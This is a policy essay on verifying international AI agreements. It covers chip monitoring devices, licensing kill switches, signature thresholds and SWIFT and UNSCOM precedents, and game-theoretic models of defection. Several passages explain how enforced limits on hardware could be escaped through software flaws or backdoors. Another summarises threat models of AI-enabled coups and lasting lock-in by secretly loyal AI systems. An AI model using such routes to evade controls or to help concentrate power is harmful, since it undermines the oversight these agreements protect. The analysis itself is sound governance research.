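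The most useful warning for AI monitoring concerns the installation and maintenance of equipment. UNSCOM's written mandate did not authorise anyone to record military messages, but whoever controlled the equipment could reportedly do so anyway. A modern monitoring device could have the same weakness. The optical splitter that Cankaya and colleagues propose would let a company see everything sent through the inspectors' cable, but not anything sent by a hidden radio transmitter, so the company would also need to open the equipment, shield it and watch the technicians.

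In other ways, Iraq is a poor comparison. It had lost a war and accepted inspections under threat, and it had no right to inspect the United States in return. In an agreement between the United States and China, each could examine the equipment and insist on having its own technicians present. They could therefore prevent much of what reportedly happened in Iraq. A smaller member state that had to accept equipment from one of them would be closer to Iraq's position.

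### From payment records to counter-terrorism

Official investigators established far more about SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages for thousands of banks. The messages contain the names of payers and payees. SWIFT kept every message for 124 days at two identical centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so that banks could recover lost data and settle disputes. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, so each centre would have held about 850 million at a time.

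After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT's American centre to hand over messages for terrorism investigations. SWIFT complied with 64 orders, which covered whole countries over periods of one to several weeks and included payments made entirely within Europe. SWIFT negotiated some limits in private. It copied messages into a US-owned "black box", which Treasury officials then searched for particular people or transactions. The press revealed the programme in June 2006.

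In the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), adopted on 22 November, European data protection authorities concluded that this use of the data was incompatible with its original commercial purpose and that the situation was illegal. They also found that SWIFT's own controls did not replace independent scrutiny. In September the Belgian authority had called the programme a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European data protection principles.

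The safeguards came later. From January 2010, SWIFT used separate European and American processing zones, so the Treasury could no longer rely on a complete copy of the data in the United States. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access to the European data but accepted a revised one, which took effect that August. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022), overseers review the Treasury's searches, SWIFT employs an auditor, and a joint team of European and American officials regularly examines a random sample of searches. The team's European members include representatives of two data protection authorities.

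In the 2022 review, the reviewers signed secrecy agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, and could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury also read their report before publication to identify any sensitive information. The European Commission says this did not hamper the work, but the public still has to take the reviewers' word for much of what they saw.

European authorities also became regular users of the programme. They made 15 search requests in the six months of the first review (2.5 a month) and 508 in the three years to November 2021 (about 14 a month). The Commission considers the programme valuable and gives examples of investigations that it helped. The safeguards made it lawful to use the data beyond its original commercial purpose, subject to outside checks, and that use then grew.

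The SWIFT case shows that a database can acquire a new purpose without being redesigned. The data was in the United States, so American authorities could legally compel the company to produce it. An archive of AI declarations would face the same risk in whatever country hosted it. States could grant the archive legal immunity, but the host's intelligence agencies might ignore it. If each company kept its own detailed records and gave the body only hashes, there would be much less to seize.

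But the case does not show that every monitoring system will eventually expose individuals. Payment messages name people, unlike a hash or a count of chips. The agreement's official purpose also remained fighting terrorism and its financing. The largest expansion happened before 2006, while the programme was secret and no independent authority supervised it.

### Giving an answer without giving away the data

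Structured transparency is a way of sharing information that lets chosen people learn an agreed fact without getting the underlying data or being able to use it for anything else. Researchers usually divide it into five requirements, which the example agreement could meet as follows.

Input privacy lets inspectors have data processed without seeing it, as in the sealed trusted cluster. Output privacy prevents them from inferring the secret from the answer, so the cluster would release "below the threshold" rather than the exact total. Input verification shows that the data is genuine, which the company's earlier hashes help establish. Output verification shows that the computers ran the approved check, which recomputation or a signed statement from the chip can support. Flow governance determines who can change these arrangements, for example by requiring both blocs to approve any new question.

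A system that met only some of these requirements could still fail badly. The SWIFT black box, for example, restricted searches but gave outsiders no control over how the Treasury used the results. The table lists the main dangers of AI monitoring and the safeguards against each.

| Danger | Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government seizes the evidence | Check data on site and keep the originals there | The company's own government can still demand them |
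| Inspectors learn more than they need | Fixed output formats, with a limit on the number of questions | Many short answers can add up to a secret |
| Monitoring reaches private devices | Put verification devices only in specialised AI chips | Those chips also process private conversations |
| Small firms and universities come under watch | High thresholds | Better training methods create pressure to lower them |
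| Someone finds a new use for old records | Deletion after a fixed period | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |
| Officials misuse the system in secret | Public audit and independent overseers | Auditors may have to keep their most important findings secret |

Some of these safeguards conflict with accurate checking. Inspectors may need old records to settle a dispute, but the longer they keep them, the more uses others can find for them. As a compromise, inspectors could delete a run's records once it has passed its checks and keep only those in dispute. Sending the raw evidence to every member state would make the evidence harder for an intruder to alter, but would also give every member's intelligence service a copy. Members could instead receive only the hashes and the finding, while the company kept the data for a joint recheck.

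The separation from personal devices is also less firm than it sounds. Aarne and Petrie would keep rule-enforcing hardware out of phones and other communication devices, and they expect an agreement could exempt consumer graphics chips. But they note that the best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work. If a few gaming chips ever became enough to train a dangerous model, governments would want to extend the rules to them. Aarne and Petrie think the benefits of doing so would probably not outweigh the drawbacks, partly because nobody could recall the chips already in people's homes.

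The verification body could allow a public audit without revealing company secrets by publishing the code that runs on its devices, the wording of every approved question, and the number of questions, refusals and deletions each year. Outsiders could then notice if the questions grew broader or more frequent. GovAI also recommends limits on the information that regulators may request, protection for whistleblowers, and ways to challenge decisions in court. These measures work best where courts are independent, so they would protect citizens of some member states much more than others.

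### Can governments already watch everyone?

Aarne and Petrie also argue that the added danger is small, because information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a state that wants it. Governments can use phone records, cameras and bank data, which reveal more about a person than a chip's operation count would. Aarne and Petrie add that if governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, they will probably impose some form of oversight anyway. The United States already monitors chip exports heavily. On this view, the realistic alternative to a privacy-protecting device is a cruder system without those protections.

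This argument is convincing for a narrow agreement on training. Nobody performs 10^26 operations at home, and a government would learn almost nothing new about a private person from a register of large clusters. The argument is weaker in three other situations.

In countries where law and public opinion restrain surveillance, an international obligation could give officials a reason to collect records that they could not otherwise justify. The monitoring might also let a government monitor people in other countries. The US Treasury already had many ways to investigate payments at home, but SWIFT also gave it records of payments between Europeans. Conversations with AI models may contain medical, legal or political questions that people have never written in a letter or asked a friend, so access to them would add a great deal to even a powerful surveillance system.

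The added risk therefore depends mainly on whether the agreement regulates how developers train models or how people use them. Inspectors can check the size of a training run without reading anyone's messages, but to check a ban on certain uses, a person or program would have to examine what people ask and what the models answer. Members of a training agreement could prohibit the verification body from collecting customers' messages in any form, and require every member's consent to lift that prohibition.

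## Who could block computation, and who could exempt themselves?

Engineers who can build a device that measures a chip's work can also build one that stops it. A monitoring system that could stop chips would create a danger separate from spying, because whoever controlled it could take computing power away from others, or secretly break the rules while holding others to them. Baker and colleagues warn that, without adequate restraints, verification could centralise power. They advise particular caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

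### Reporting, enforcing and licensing

A guarantee processor, the small computer sealed in beside an AI chip, could do any of three jobs, depending on its firmware.

A reporting device signs statements about the chip's work and never interferes with that work. If the company in the example agreement trained for 300 days instead of the declared 100, its chips would keep working, but the signed total would no longer match the declaration. The other members would have to decide how to respond. A state that wanted to leave the agreement could stop reporting the same day.

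A rule-enforcing device blocks computation that breaks rules the members agreed on in advance. Petrie and colleagues say that if a device can check a claim by itself, it can probably enforce a rule about it. To limit training, for example, the processors would add up the operations behind each model and block any step that took the total over the limit, including a step that merged two smaller runs. They could also halt training until the model passed a safety test. The rules would normally be the same for every device, and members would change them by signing a firmware update.

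A licensing device blocks the chip unless it holds a current licence signed by an authority. The authority can stop one company's chips and leave a competitor's running. Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so they could block a message telling it to stop, but they could not forge the signature on a new licence.

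| Design | What happens to prohibited work | What a controller could do | How a state could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | It continues, and members can learn of it | Ask intrusive questions, or punish refusals by other means | Stop reporting |
| Rule-enforcing | The device blocks it | Restrict everyone at once, or write a rule that mainly hurts one state | Defeat the devices, or make chips without them |
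| Licensing | The device blocks it once the licence runs out | Stop the chips of a chosen state, company or person | Defeat the devices, or make chips without them |

A reporting device can become a licensing device without new hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip if the owner missed a regular update. Whoever signed the updates could then shut down every chip by withholding the next update, even if the members had only agreed to reporting. In the example agreement, an outdated device could instead stop signing statements and leave the chip running. Owners might then put off security fixes, but inspectors would notice that the statements had stopped.

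Location checks can also become a way to block computation. A chip that signs replies to a nearby server only reports its location. But if the firmware blocks the chip whenever it can't reach an approved server, whoever runs the server can switch the chip off by not responding to it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could hide their identity when they contact the server, so that its operator could not target a particular chip, and that they could accept replies from several countries' servers. However, an operator could still ignore every chip that hid its identity.

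Petrie and colleagues think automatic enforcement could help where punishment may not deter, as with a terrorist group that is indifferent to it or a state powerful enough to resist it. Licences could also stop a government from claiming that a shipment of chips had disappeared while secretly using it, because chips that needed licences would be useless if nobody had issued any. Aarne and Petrie add that if devices reliably enforced the rules, most chips might need little tracking or inspection. Members might then reduce surveillance, but only by accepting more control over their chips.

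States could also bind themselves without giving anyone else control of their devices. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments in which an owner locks its own devices to a rule for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early. Two rivals might each commit for 90 days not to train above a limit, and promise to renew after 60. If one failed to renew, the other would have 30 days' warning. They could take turns committing a tenth of their devices, so that neither had to commit everything first. However, a state that caught its rival cheating would still be bound until its own commitment expired.

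### Cutting off someone else's chips

Governments already deny computing power to rivals by refusing to sell them chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar the sale of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

A sales ban doesn't affect chips the buyer already owns, but a licence requirement built into those chips could be used to shut them down. If the 30,000 chips in the example cluster had 30-day licences with staggered expiry dates, 1,000 would shut down each day after the authority stopped renewing them, and the whole cluster would be off within a month. With one-year licences, the cluster would lose about 80 chips a day. Its owner would have more time to negotiate or find replacements, but a dangerous user would also have more time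 to finish its work.

A government can already raid a data centre within its borders or cut off its electricity. Licences would let it stop computation more quietly and precisely. One official could refuse to renew the licences of a newspaper's or opposition party's cloud provider, without sending in the police or affecting anyone nearby. The harm would grow as companies, armies and public services came to depend on AI.

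Some governments might want a mutual veto, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie consider in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. They do not expect states to use the veto regularly, but a country that was falling behind could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. This would artificially create the kind of mutual vulnerability that Daley thinks some nuclear treaties depended on and an AI agreement might lack. But in a crisis, each side might rush to shut down the other's chips before losing its own. If a state had secretly freed its chips from the licensing system, its rivals could not shut them down this way.

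### Escaping alone

Suppose seven states go further than the example agreement and set their devices to block any training run above 10^26 operations. All seven must sign any change. One of them then finds a software flaw that lets it remove the limit from its own 600,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twenty times the limit that still applies to the other six.

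When the other six find out, they will want to repair the flaw or lift the limit from their own chips, but either change needs the cheater's signature. If the devices also stop working without regular updates, the cheater can refuse to sign those too, and the other states' chips will shut down while its own keep running.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state in this position could gain a substantial advantage, and its rivals might take drastic action to stop it. They think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. Under a reporting agreement, by contrast, the other six could begin larger runs as soon as they discovered the cheating, because their chips would not be restricted.

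Under enforced rules, the other six states could also free themselves if every state used the same design, because all their devices would have the same software flaw. The cheater's advantage would last only until they worked out how it had exploited the flaw. A backdoor that required a secret key would be worse, because knowing that it existed would not be enough to use it.

A state can also exempt itself for a shorter time without breaking into anything. If the members approve a stricter rule and owners can choose when to install it, one government could wait until everyone else has installed it. For a few weeks, only its chips would still be working under the looser rule.

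### From control of chips to lasting control of a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might use control of AI to take control of a country. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. The argument assumes that AI systems will become able to do much of this work and that a small group could command them, either because the systems are loyal to a leader (openly or in secret) or because nobody else has access to systems as capable.

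Control of the hardware would mainly affect who could use it. A government that could refuse licences to everyone else could stop its opponents from running their models, so it would not need a better model than theirs. A government that alone escaped a shared limit could train a model that nobody else could. Neither power would be enough for a coup, since the plotters would still need AI systems that obeyed them and some way to use force. Reporting devices could even make a coup harder, because a large training run would be harder to hide.

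*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines how long such a regime might last. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do essentially any task at least as well as people can. Past regimes have changed because leaders died, successors had other aims, subordinates disobeyed or outsiders defeated them. A regime run by AI systems could store an exact description of its aims, correct copying errors, and check each new system against the original. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such a regime could feasibly pursue the same aims for millions of years, and possibly trillions, though they do not argue that this is likely.

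Their conclusion depends on three large assumptions: that developers can build artificial general intelligence, that they can make it reliably pursue the aims they give it, and that the institution is strong enough that no outside rival can overthrow it. A monopoly on licences would help only with the last, by preventing rivals from running competing systems. Even then, the controller would need to stop other countries from making unrestricted chips, and to keep replacing its own as they wore out. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. They suggest states might deliberately keep it that way, so that none could leave an agreement and quickly build a supply of unrestricted chips.

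### The dispute over chip location

Governments and companies are already arguing about a much weaker form of control. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who reportedly said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

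Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Within days it added that they "do not and should not have kill switches" because such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This objection is strongest against a secret mechanism controlled by one government. Rivals could publish the design of a shared mechanism and require both sides' signatures, but it would still be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to shut down an enemy's computers.

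The American proposal at the centre of the dispute is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. It would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced chips are. They might do this through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is a reporting requirement, and knowing where a chip is does not let anyone turn it off. The original Senate bill is more open-ended. It would require location checks within 180 days and later phase in stronger protections, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

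The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would not enable government surveillance and would let the United States approve more exports without fear of losing track of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

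The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan. As of 5 December, the chip security bill had not become law.

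On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress.

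Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from data about the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The research centre CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to detect a chip's move from Singapore to Shanghai, but not its move to another building in the same city. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about one for every 200 frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

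The software's purpose has already widened. In May 2026 Nvidia was offering it free to monitor the health and integrity of large groups of chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Six months later Nvidia announced that it would be compulsory for some customers. The new requirement also covers only foreign cloud companies, and an American agency carries out the audits. That is reasonable for a country enforcing its own export laws, but between rivals it would exempt the state that ran the checks. China's questions about the H20 suggest how it would react to such an arrangement, even if the chips could report but not block computation.

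### How many signatures?

If members want devices that can block computation, they have to decide how many of them must approve a change to the rules. Suppose seven states hold signing keys and decide independently. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a good change, such as the repair of a flaw, and a 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. If all seven must sign, the chance of passing is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, for a good change and 0.2^7, or about 0.001 per cent, for an abusive one. If fewer signatures are required, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of every combination with enough signatures.

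| Signatures required | Good change passes | Abusive change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 48% | 0.001% |
| 6 of 7 | 85% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 7 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 3% |

A five-of-seven rule looks like a good compromise because it lets through twice as many good changes as unanimity and still stops nearly all abusive ones, but the small risk adds up over repeated proposals. If someone proposed 100 abusive changes over the years, and the states judged each one afresh, the chance that at least one passed would be 37 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent under unanimity.

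Real states do not decide independently. If five of the seven belonged to an alliance that always voted together, an abusive change would pass whenever the alliance supported it, or 20 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent. Requiring unanimity would keep the figure below 1 per cent, because the two states outside the alliance would also have to sign.

Abuse may also benefit most signatories at the expense of one. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. If five of seven states must approve the rule, and each of the other six has a 90 per cent chance of supporting it, it would pass 89 per cent of the time even if the affected state voted against it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto, or on enough votes to block a rule alone. With seven votes in total and five needed to pass a rule,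 a state would have to hold three. Smaller states could share a veto as a group.

A veto also has drawbacks. The member most willing to take risks can block every new safeguard, and a cheater can prevent the others from repairing a flaw. One option would be to require all seven signatures to add a restriction but only five to remove one. Five honest states could then free their chips from a limit that another member had secretly escaped. But five states could also remove a valuable safety rule over the objections of the other two.

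For licences, the number of signatures has the opposite effect. If any one of seven states can grant a licence, an owner loses its chips only if all seven refuse. Suppose each state has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an innocent owner. Only about 0.001 per cent of innocent owners would fail to get a licence. But if each state had a 90 per cent chance of rightly refusing a dangerous owner, all seven would refuse only 48 per cent of the time, so more than half of dangerous owners would get a licence.

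If every licence needed all seven signatures, a single state could shut anyone down, and 79 per cent of innocent owners would face at least one refusal. A compromise would be to require three signatures, so that denying a licence would take five refusals. This would stop 97 per cent of dangerous owners and 0.5 per cent of innocent ones.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the version in which any one of seven major states can grant a licence, because it makes denial hard to abuse. But each of those states could license its own chips, so the system could not restrain any of them. It would work only against owners whom all seven refused to license. It also would not protect a company from its own government, which could seize the company's chips even if they were licensed.

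### Expiry, free computation and limits on future rules

Members might give each set of rules an expiry date so that nobody could keep using an old version. If the chips shut down on that date, any state with a veto can threaten the others by refusing to sign the next version. If the chips instead become unrestricted, a state that dislikes the rules can escape them by waiting for them to expire.

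Aarne and Petrie propose requiring all the major states to sign new rules, but letting a smaller number extend existing ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, no state could shut down the others by itself. But a government might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but if there were only three blocs, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown. Each state could instead keep its signing key inside a protected device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state could not approve two conflicting versions, though nobody has yet worked out the details.

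A guaranteed minimum of computation would limit the damage from any shutdown. Chips that lost their licence would fall back on a permanent set of permissions, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. These permissions might allow any work on a sufficiently small cluster whose outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one. They might also allow approved programs at any scale, such as an existing model running with its safeguards. A hospital that used such a model could keep using it even if every government refused to license the hospital's chips.

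Members could not reliably correct a permanent permission later. If training methods improved threefold a year, then five years from now a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could do as much as about 24,000 can do today. Even if small clusters gained less, members would be making a promise about technology they couldn't predict. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. Aarne and Petrie expect a guaranteed minimum to be too difficult for early versions of the devices. They also doubt that major states would accept it as a substitute for a veto, since it would not let them develop frontier models.

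Members could also restrict what future rules may contain. The most useful restriction would forbid rules that favour or disadvantage a particular state, but engineers don't know how to express that precisely enough for a device to check. A simpler option is a ratchet, which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. Designers could achieve this by letting owners decline updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. The ratchet would protect owners from new controls, but it would also prevent members from responding to new dangers or making everyone fix a security flaw. Members would have to start with very strict rules and add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe.

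The example agreement does not forbid any training run, so its members could avoid most of these problems by choosing instruments that cannot block anything. A current probe clamped around a power cable cannot stop a chip, and neither can a passive splitter that copies the light in a fibre. But data has to pass through guarantee processors and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, so whoever controls these devices could interrupt it.

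## Would a body that only reports stay limited once it finds a breach?

A verification body that has no way to stop a chip can only report a broken rule. Sceptics think this makes it unstable, because it sits somewhere between no authority and a government. They say that states nobody can compel might cheat until the agreement collapsed, or that each evasion might justify giving the body another power until it governed the activity it was supposed to check.

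### Why a limited authority might not last

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that every international order short of a world state is unstable. Competition between states produces ever more destructive weapons, which makes war harder to bear. People and nations also want others to recognise them as equals with secure rights, and many will fight for that recognition. Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages: lawless rivalry, mutual respect for sovereignty, a community that settles disputes peacefully, collective security, and finally a world state.

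Under collective security, members defend one another but remain sovereign. This is the stage most like an AI agreement, although a verification body would require far less of its members. Wendt considers it unstable because nobody has the right to stop a member from leaving and rearming. Weak members also lack lasting protection, since a strong state that respects their rights today may later stop doing so. The system might slide back towards rivalry for a while, but Wendt expects memories of past wars and pressure from weaker states to move it forward again. The great powers would resist longest, until destructive weapons had spread widely enough for smaller states and groups to threaten them.

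Wendt defines a world state as an organisation with a legitimate monopoly on organised violence. It would not need a single army or leader, and countries could keep control of their own economies and cultures. He thinks a fully developed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world. He doubts that a despotic world state would last, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition.

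Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little except death lies beyond human free will. Wendt's theory is also hard to test, because he treats any collapse as a temporary setback. He guesses that a world state will take another 100 to 200 years, so an arrangement he calls unstable could easily outlast the technology it regulates. His reasoning also concerns the control of armed force, and gives no particular reason to think that a body that counts chips must acquire an army.

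Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, denies that states must choose between anarchy and hierarchy. In a 1995 article, *The Philadelphian system*, he describes a third structure between them, "negarchy", whose members restrain one another so that none can dominate. His historical example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. It ended in civil war, which suggests that a middle position can last for generations but may not be permanent.

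Deudney's theory counts despotism at home as a threat to security, alongside attack from abroad. An AI agreement could apply the same idea by letting each bloc examine the other's monitoring equipment and requiring both to approve any change to it. Deudney supports the principle behind a limited verification body, but he concludes in *Bounding Power* that modern technology has made a mutually restraining world government necessary, which would be a much larger institution.

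### What would keep states in an agreement nobody enforces?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether states would abandon an AI agreement. Two rival blocs have agreed to avoid dangerous development. If one breaks the agreement, the other does too, and they race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both. The game needs only a few quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
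- Winning the race is worth W.
- Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0.
- The race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe.
- If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that broke the agreement first has a probability q of winning.

Breaking the agreement is therefore worth W × (1 − d) × q on average, and neither bloc gains by breaking it as long as

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

In this game, the danger of the renewed race deters cheating, and no central authority punishes anyone. A body that detects cheating quickly helps by keeping q close to 50 per cent.

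In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and d, the risk of catastrophe, at 10 per cent. Cooperation then holds if the first bloc to defect has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They round this to 75 per cent in their main text, but at exactly 75 per cent cooperation narrowly fails, because defection is worth 1.01 and cooperation is worth 1. The risk of catastrophe would have to be slightly above 11 per cent for cooperation to hold.

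The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher without coordination. But the game depends on the risk that governments perceive, and they may not share the researchers' view.

The value of winning, W, is even less certain. A government that wants only to keep what it has would put W near 1. One that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. The table shows how much this choice matters.

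| Value of winning (W) | With a 10% catastrophe risk, cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below | Catastrophe risk needed if that chance is 75% | Catastrophe risk needed if that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 89% | None | None |
| 1.5 | 74% | 11% | None |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | Anything above zero |
| 3 | 37% | 56% | 33% |
| 5 | 22% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 87% | 80% |

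With a 10 per cent risk, cooperation fails once W passes about 2.2, even if the first defector gains no head start at all. Better monitoring cannot help beyond that point, because an even race already looks more attractive than the agreement. If the risk is high enough, on the other hand, cooperation holds however good the defector's chances are. The inequality puts that level at 1 − 1/W, or 33 per cent when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives it as 1/W, which is correct only when W is 2.)

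Two of the game's assumptions make cooperation look easier than it may be. The first is that losing to a human rival is worth 0, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer it to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.2, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 70. The second is that the agreement removes the major risks, whereas the example agreement only requires states to declare large training runs. If the agreement removed none of the 10 per cent risk, the limit would be 67 per cent. But a state would also gain less by breaking the agreement, because it could declare the same training run and carry it out lawfully.

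The game also suggests how hard it would be to win over the leader Daley worries about, one that expects a lasting monopoly and so has no reason to warn its rival. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a W of 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk would value the race at 1.08 times as much as the agreement, so its rival could win it over with concessions that made the agreement 8 per cent more valuable. If the leader put W at 5, it would value the race at 3.6 times as much as the agreement, and no realistic concession would be large enough.

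Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and he assumes one for his analysis. He thinks this interest depends on doubt about whether a lead would last and on the high cost of an emergency effort to catch up. Either condition could change after the agreement began. A state that joined as an equal might pull ahead and reconsider whether restraint still served its interests, even if the verification body had done its job perfectly.

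The claim that a body without force must collapse is therefore too strong, but it applies if at least one leading government values winning several times as much as the present balance of power.

### When built-in rules would be more stable

Aarne and Petrie think devices that enforce the rules may be less safe than a reporting agreement, even though a state can abandon a reporting agreement overnight. If one state defected, they argue, its rival could quit a reporting agreement at once but would need time to free restricted chips. Suppose that this delay raised the defector's chance of winning from 55 to 80 per cent. With W at 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk, the value of defecting would rise from 0.74 to 1.08, enough to make it worthwhile.

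The comparison reverses if a short breach could be decisive. A state that could gain an unbeatable lead before anyone reacted would not care how quickly its rivals could leave the agreement. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie reasoned that if verification worked almost in real time, such a breach would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible.

Some checks in the example agreement would be much slower. Recomputing a sample from the 100-day run would take another 30 days on 1,000 chips, so a false record might not be discovered until more than four months after the run began. Power readings could arrive daily, but they have a wide margin of error. The case for reporting is strongest when quick, crude measurements can reveal a large breach and the slower checks only fill in the details.

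Reporting also leaves members with plenty of unrestricted computing. If the agreement collapsed, they could suddenly use it for dangerous methods they had avoided. In the game, this makes states less willing to defect because it raises the risk of catastrophe. It would also make the outcome worse if one defected anyway.

### Following one unclear result

In the game, it is always clear whether a state has breached the agreement, but real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection to training a model in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement's survival may depend on how well states handle the cases in between.

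Suppose the company in the example agreement finishes its declared run, and the verification body recomputes 24 of the 2,400 hourly segments. One does not match, and the company blames a software fault. If each honestly reported segment has a 1 per cent chance of failing the test, an honest company would have at least one mismatch about 21 per cent of the time, so this mismatch is a reason to look further but not to accuse anyone.

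The body could recompute another 48 segments. An honest company would have three or more mismatches among them about 1 per cent of the time, while a company that had faked a tenth of its segments would have that many about 91 per cent of the time, assuming every faked segment failed the test. This second check requires no new kind of access. It would take 60 days on the same 1,000 chips, or 15 days on 4,000, so a larger trusted cluster would leave less time for suspicion to build.

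If the second sample contains five mismatches, the body's engineers can conclude that the record is probably false, but not whether the state knew or what the company was doing instead. The body asks for the site's maintenance logs and a visit, then reports what it has learned, including any refusal. Each member decides for itself whether the state has broken the agreement.

This arrangement keeps the inspectors out of politics but leaves governments free to interpret the findings in bad faith. A government that distrusts its rival can treat an open question as proof of guilt, and an ally of the accused can dismiss strong evidence as a technical fault. In Daley's version of the agreement, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. They might agree, for example, that unexplained mismatches at a site lead to closer checks there for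 a year, and that refusing a visit allows other members to withhold their own declarations.

### Responses up to destroying hardware

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, and it provides for much harsher responses to a breach. The table compares the treaty with the example agreement.

| Decision | Example agreement | MIRI draft |
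|---|---|---|
| Who explains a suspicious result? | The state, at the body's request | The accused state, within five days |
| Who can require a visit? | Nobody; the body records a refusal | The executive council, by consensus, with access within 24 hours |
| Who decides that there was a breach? | Each member for itself | The executive council |
| What can follow? | Whatever members choose, including sanctions or leaving | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions or "Protective Actions" |
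| What happens if a state leaves? | It stops declaring its runs | It gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large clusters and chip-making equipment |

Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden effort to build superintelligence could take them against any country, signatory or not. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a government.

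Another provision widens these powers by having officials assume that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, so a company that secretly carried out a larger run for an ordinary commercial purpose could fall under that assumption.

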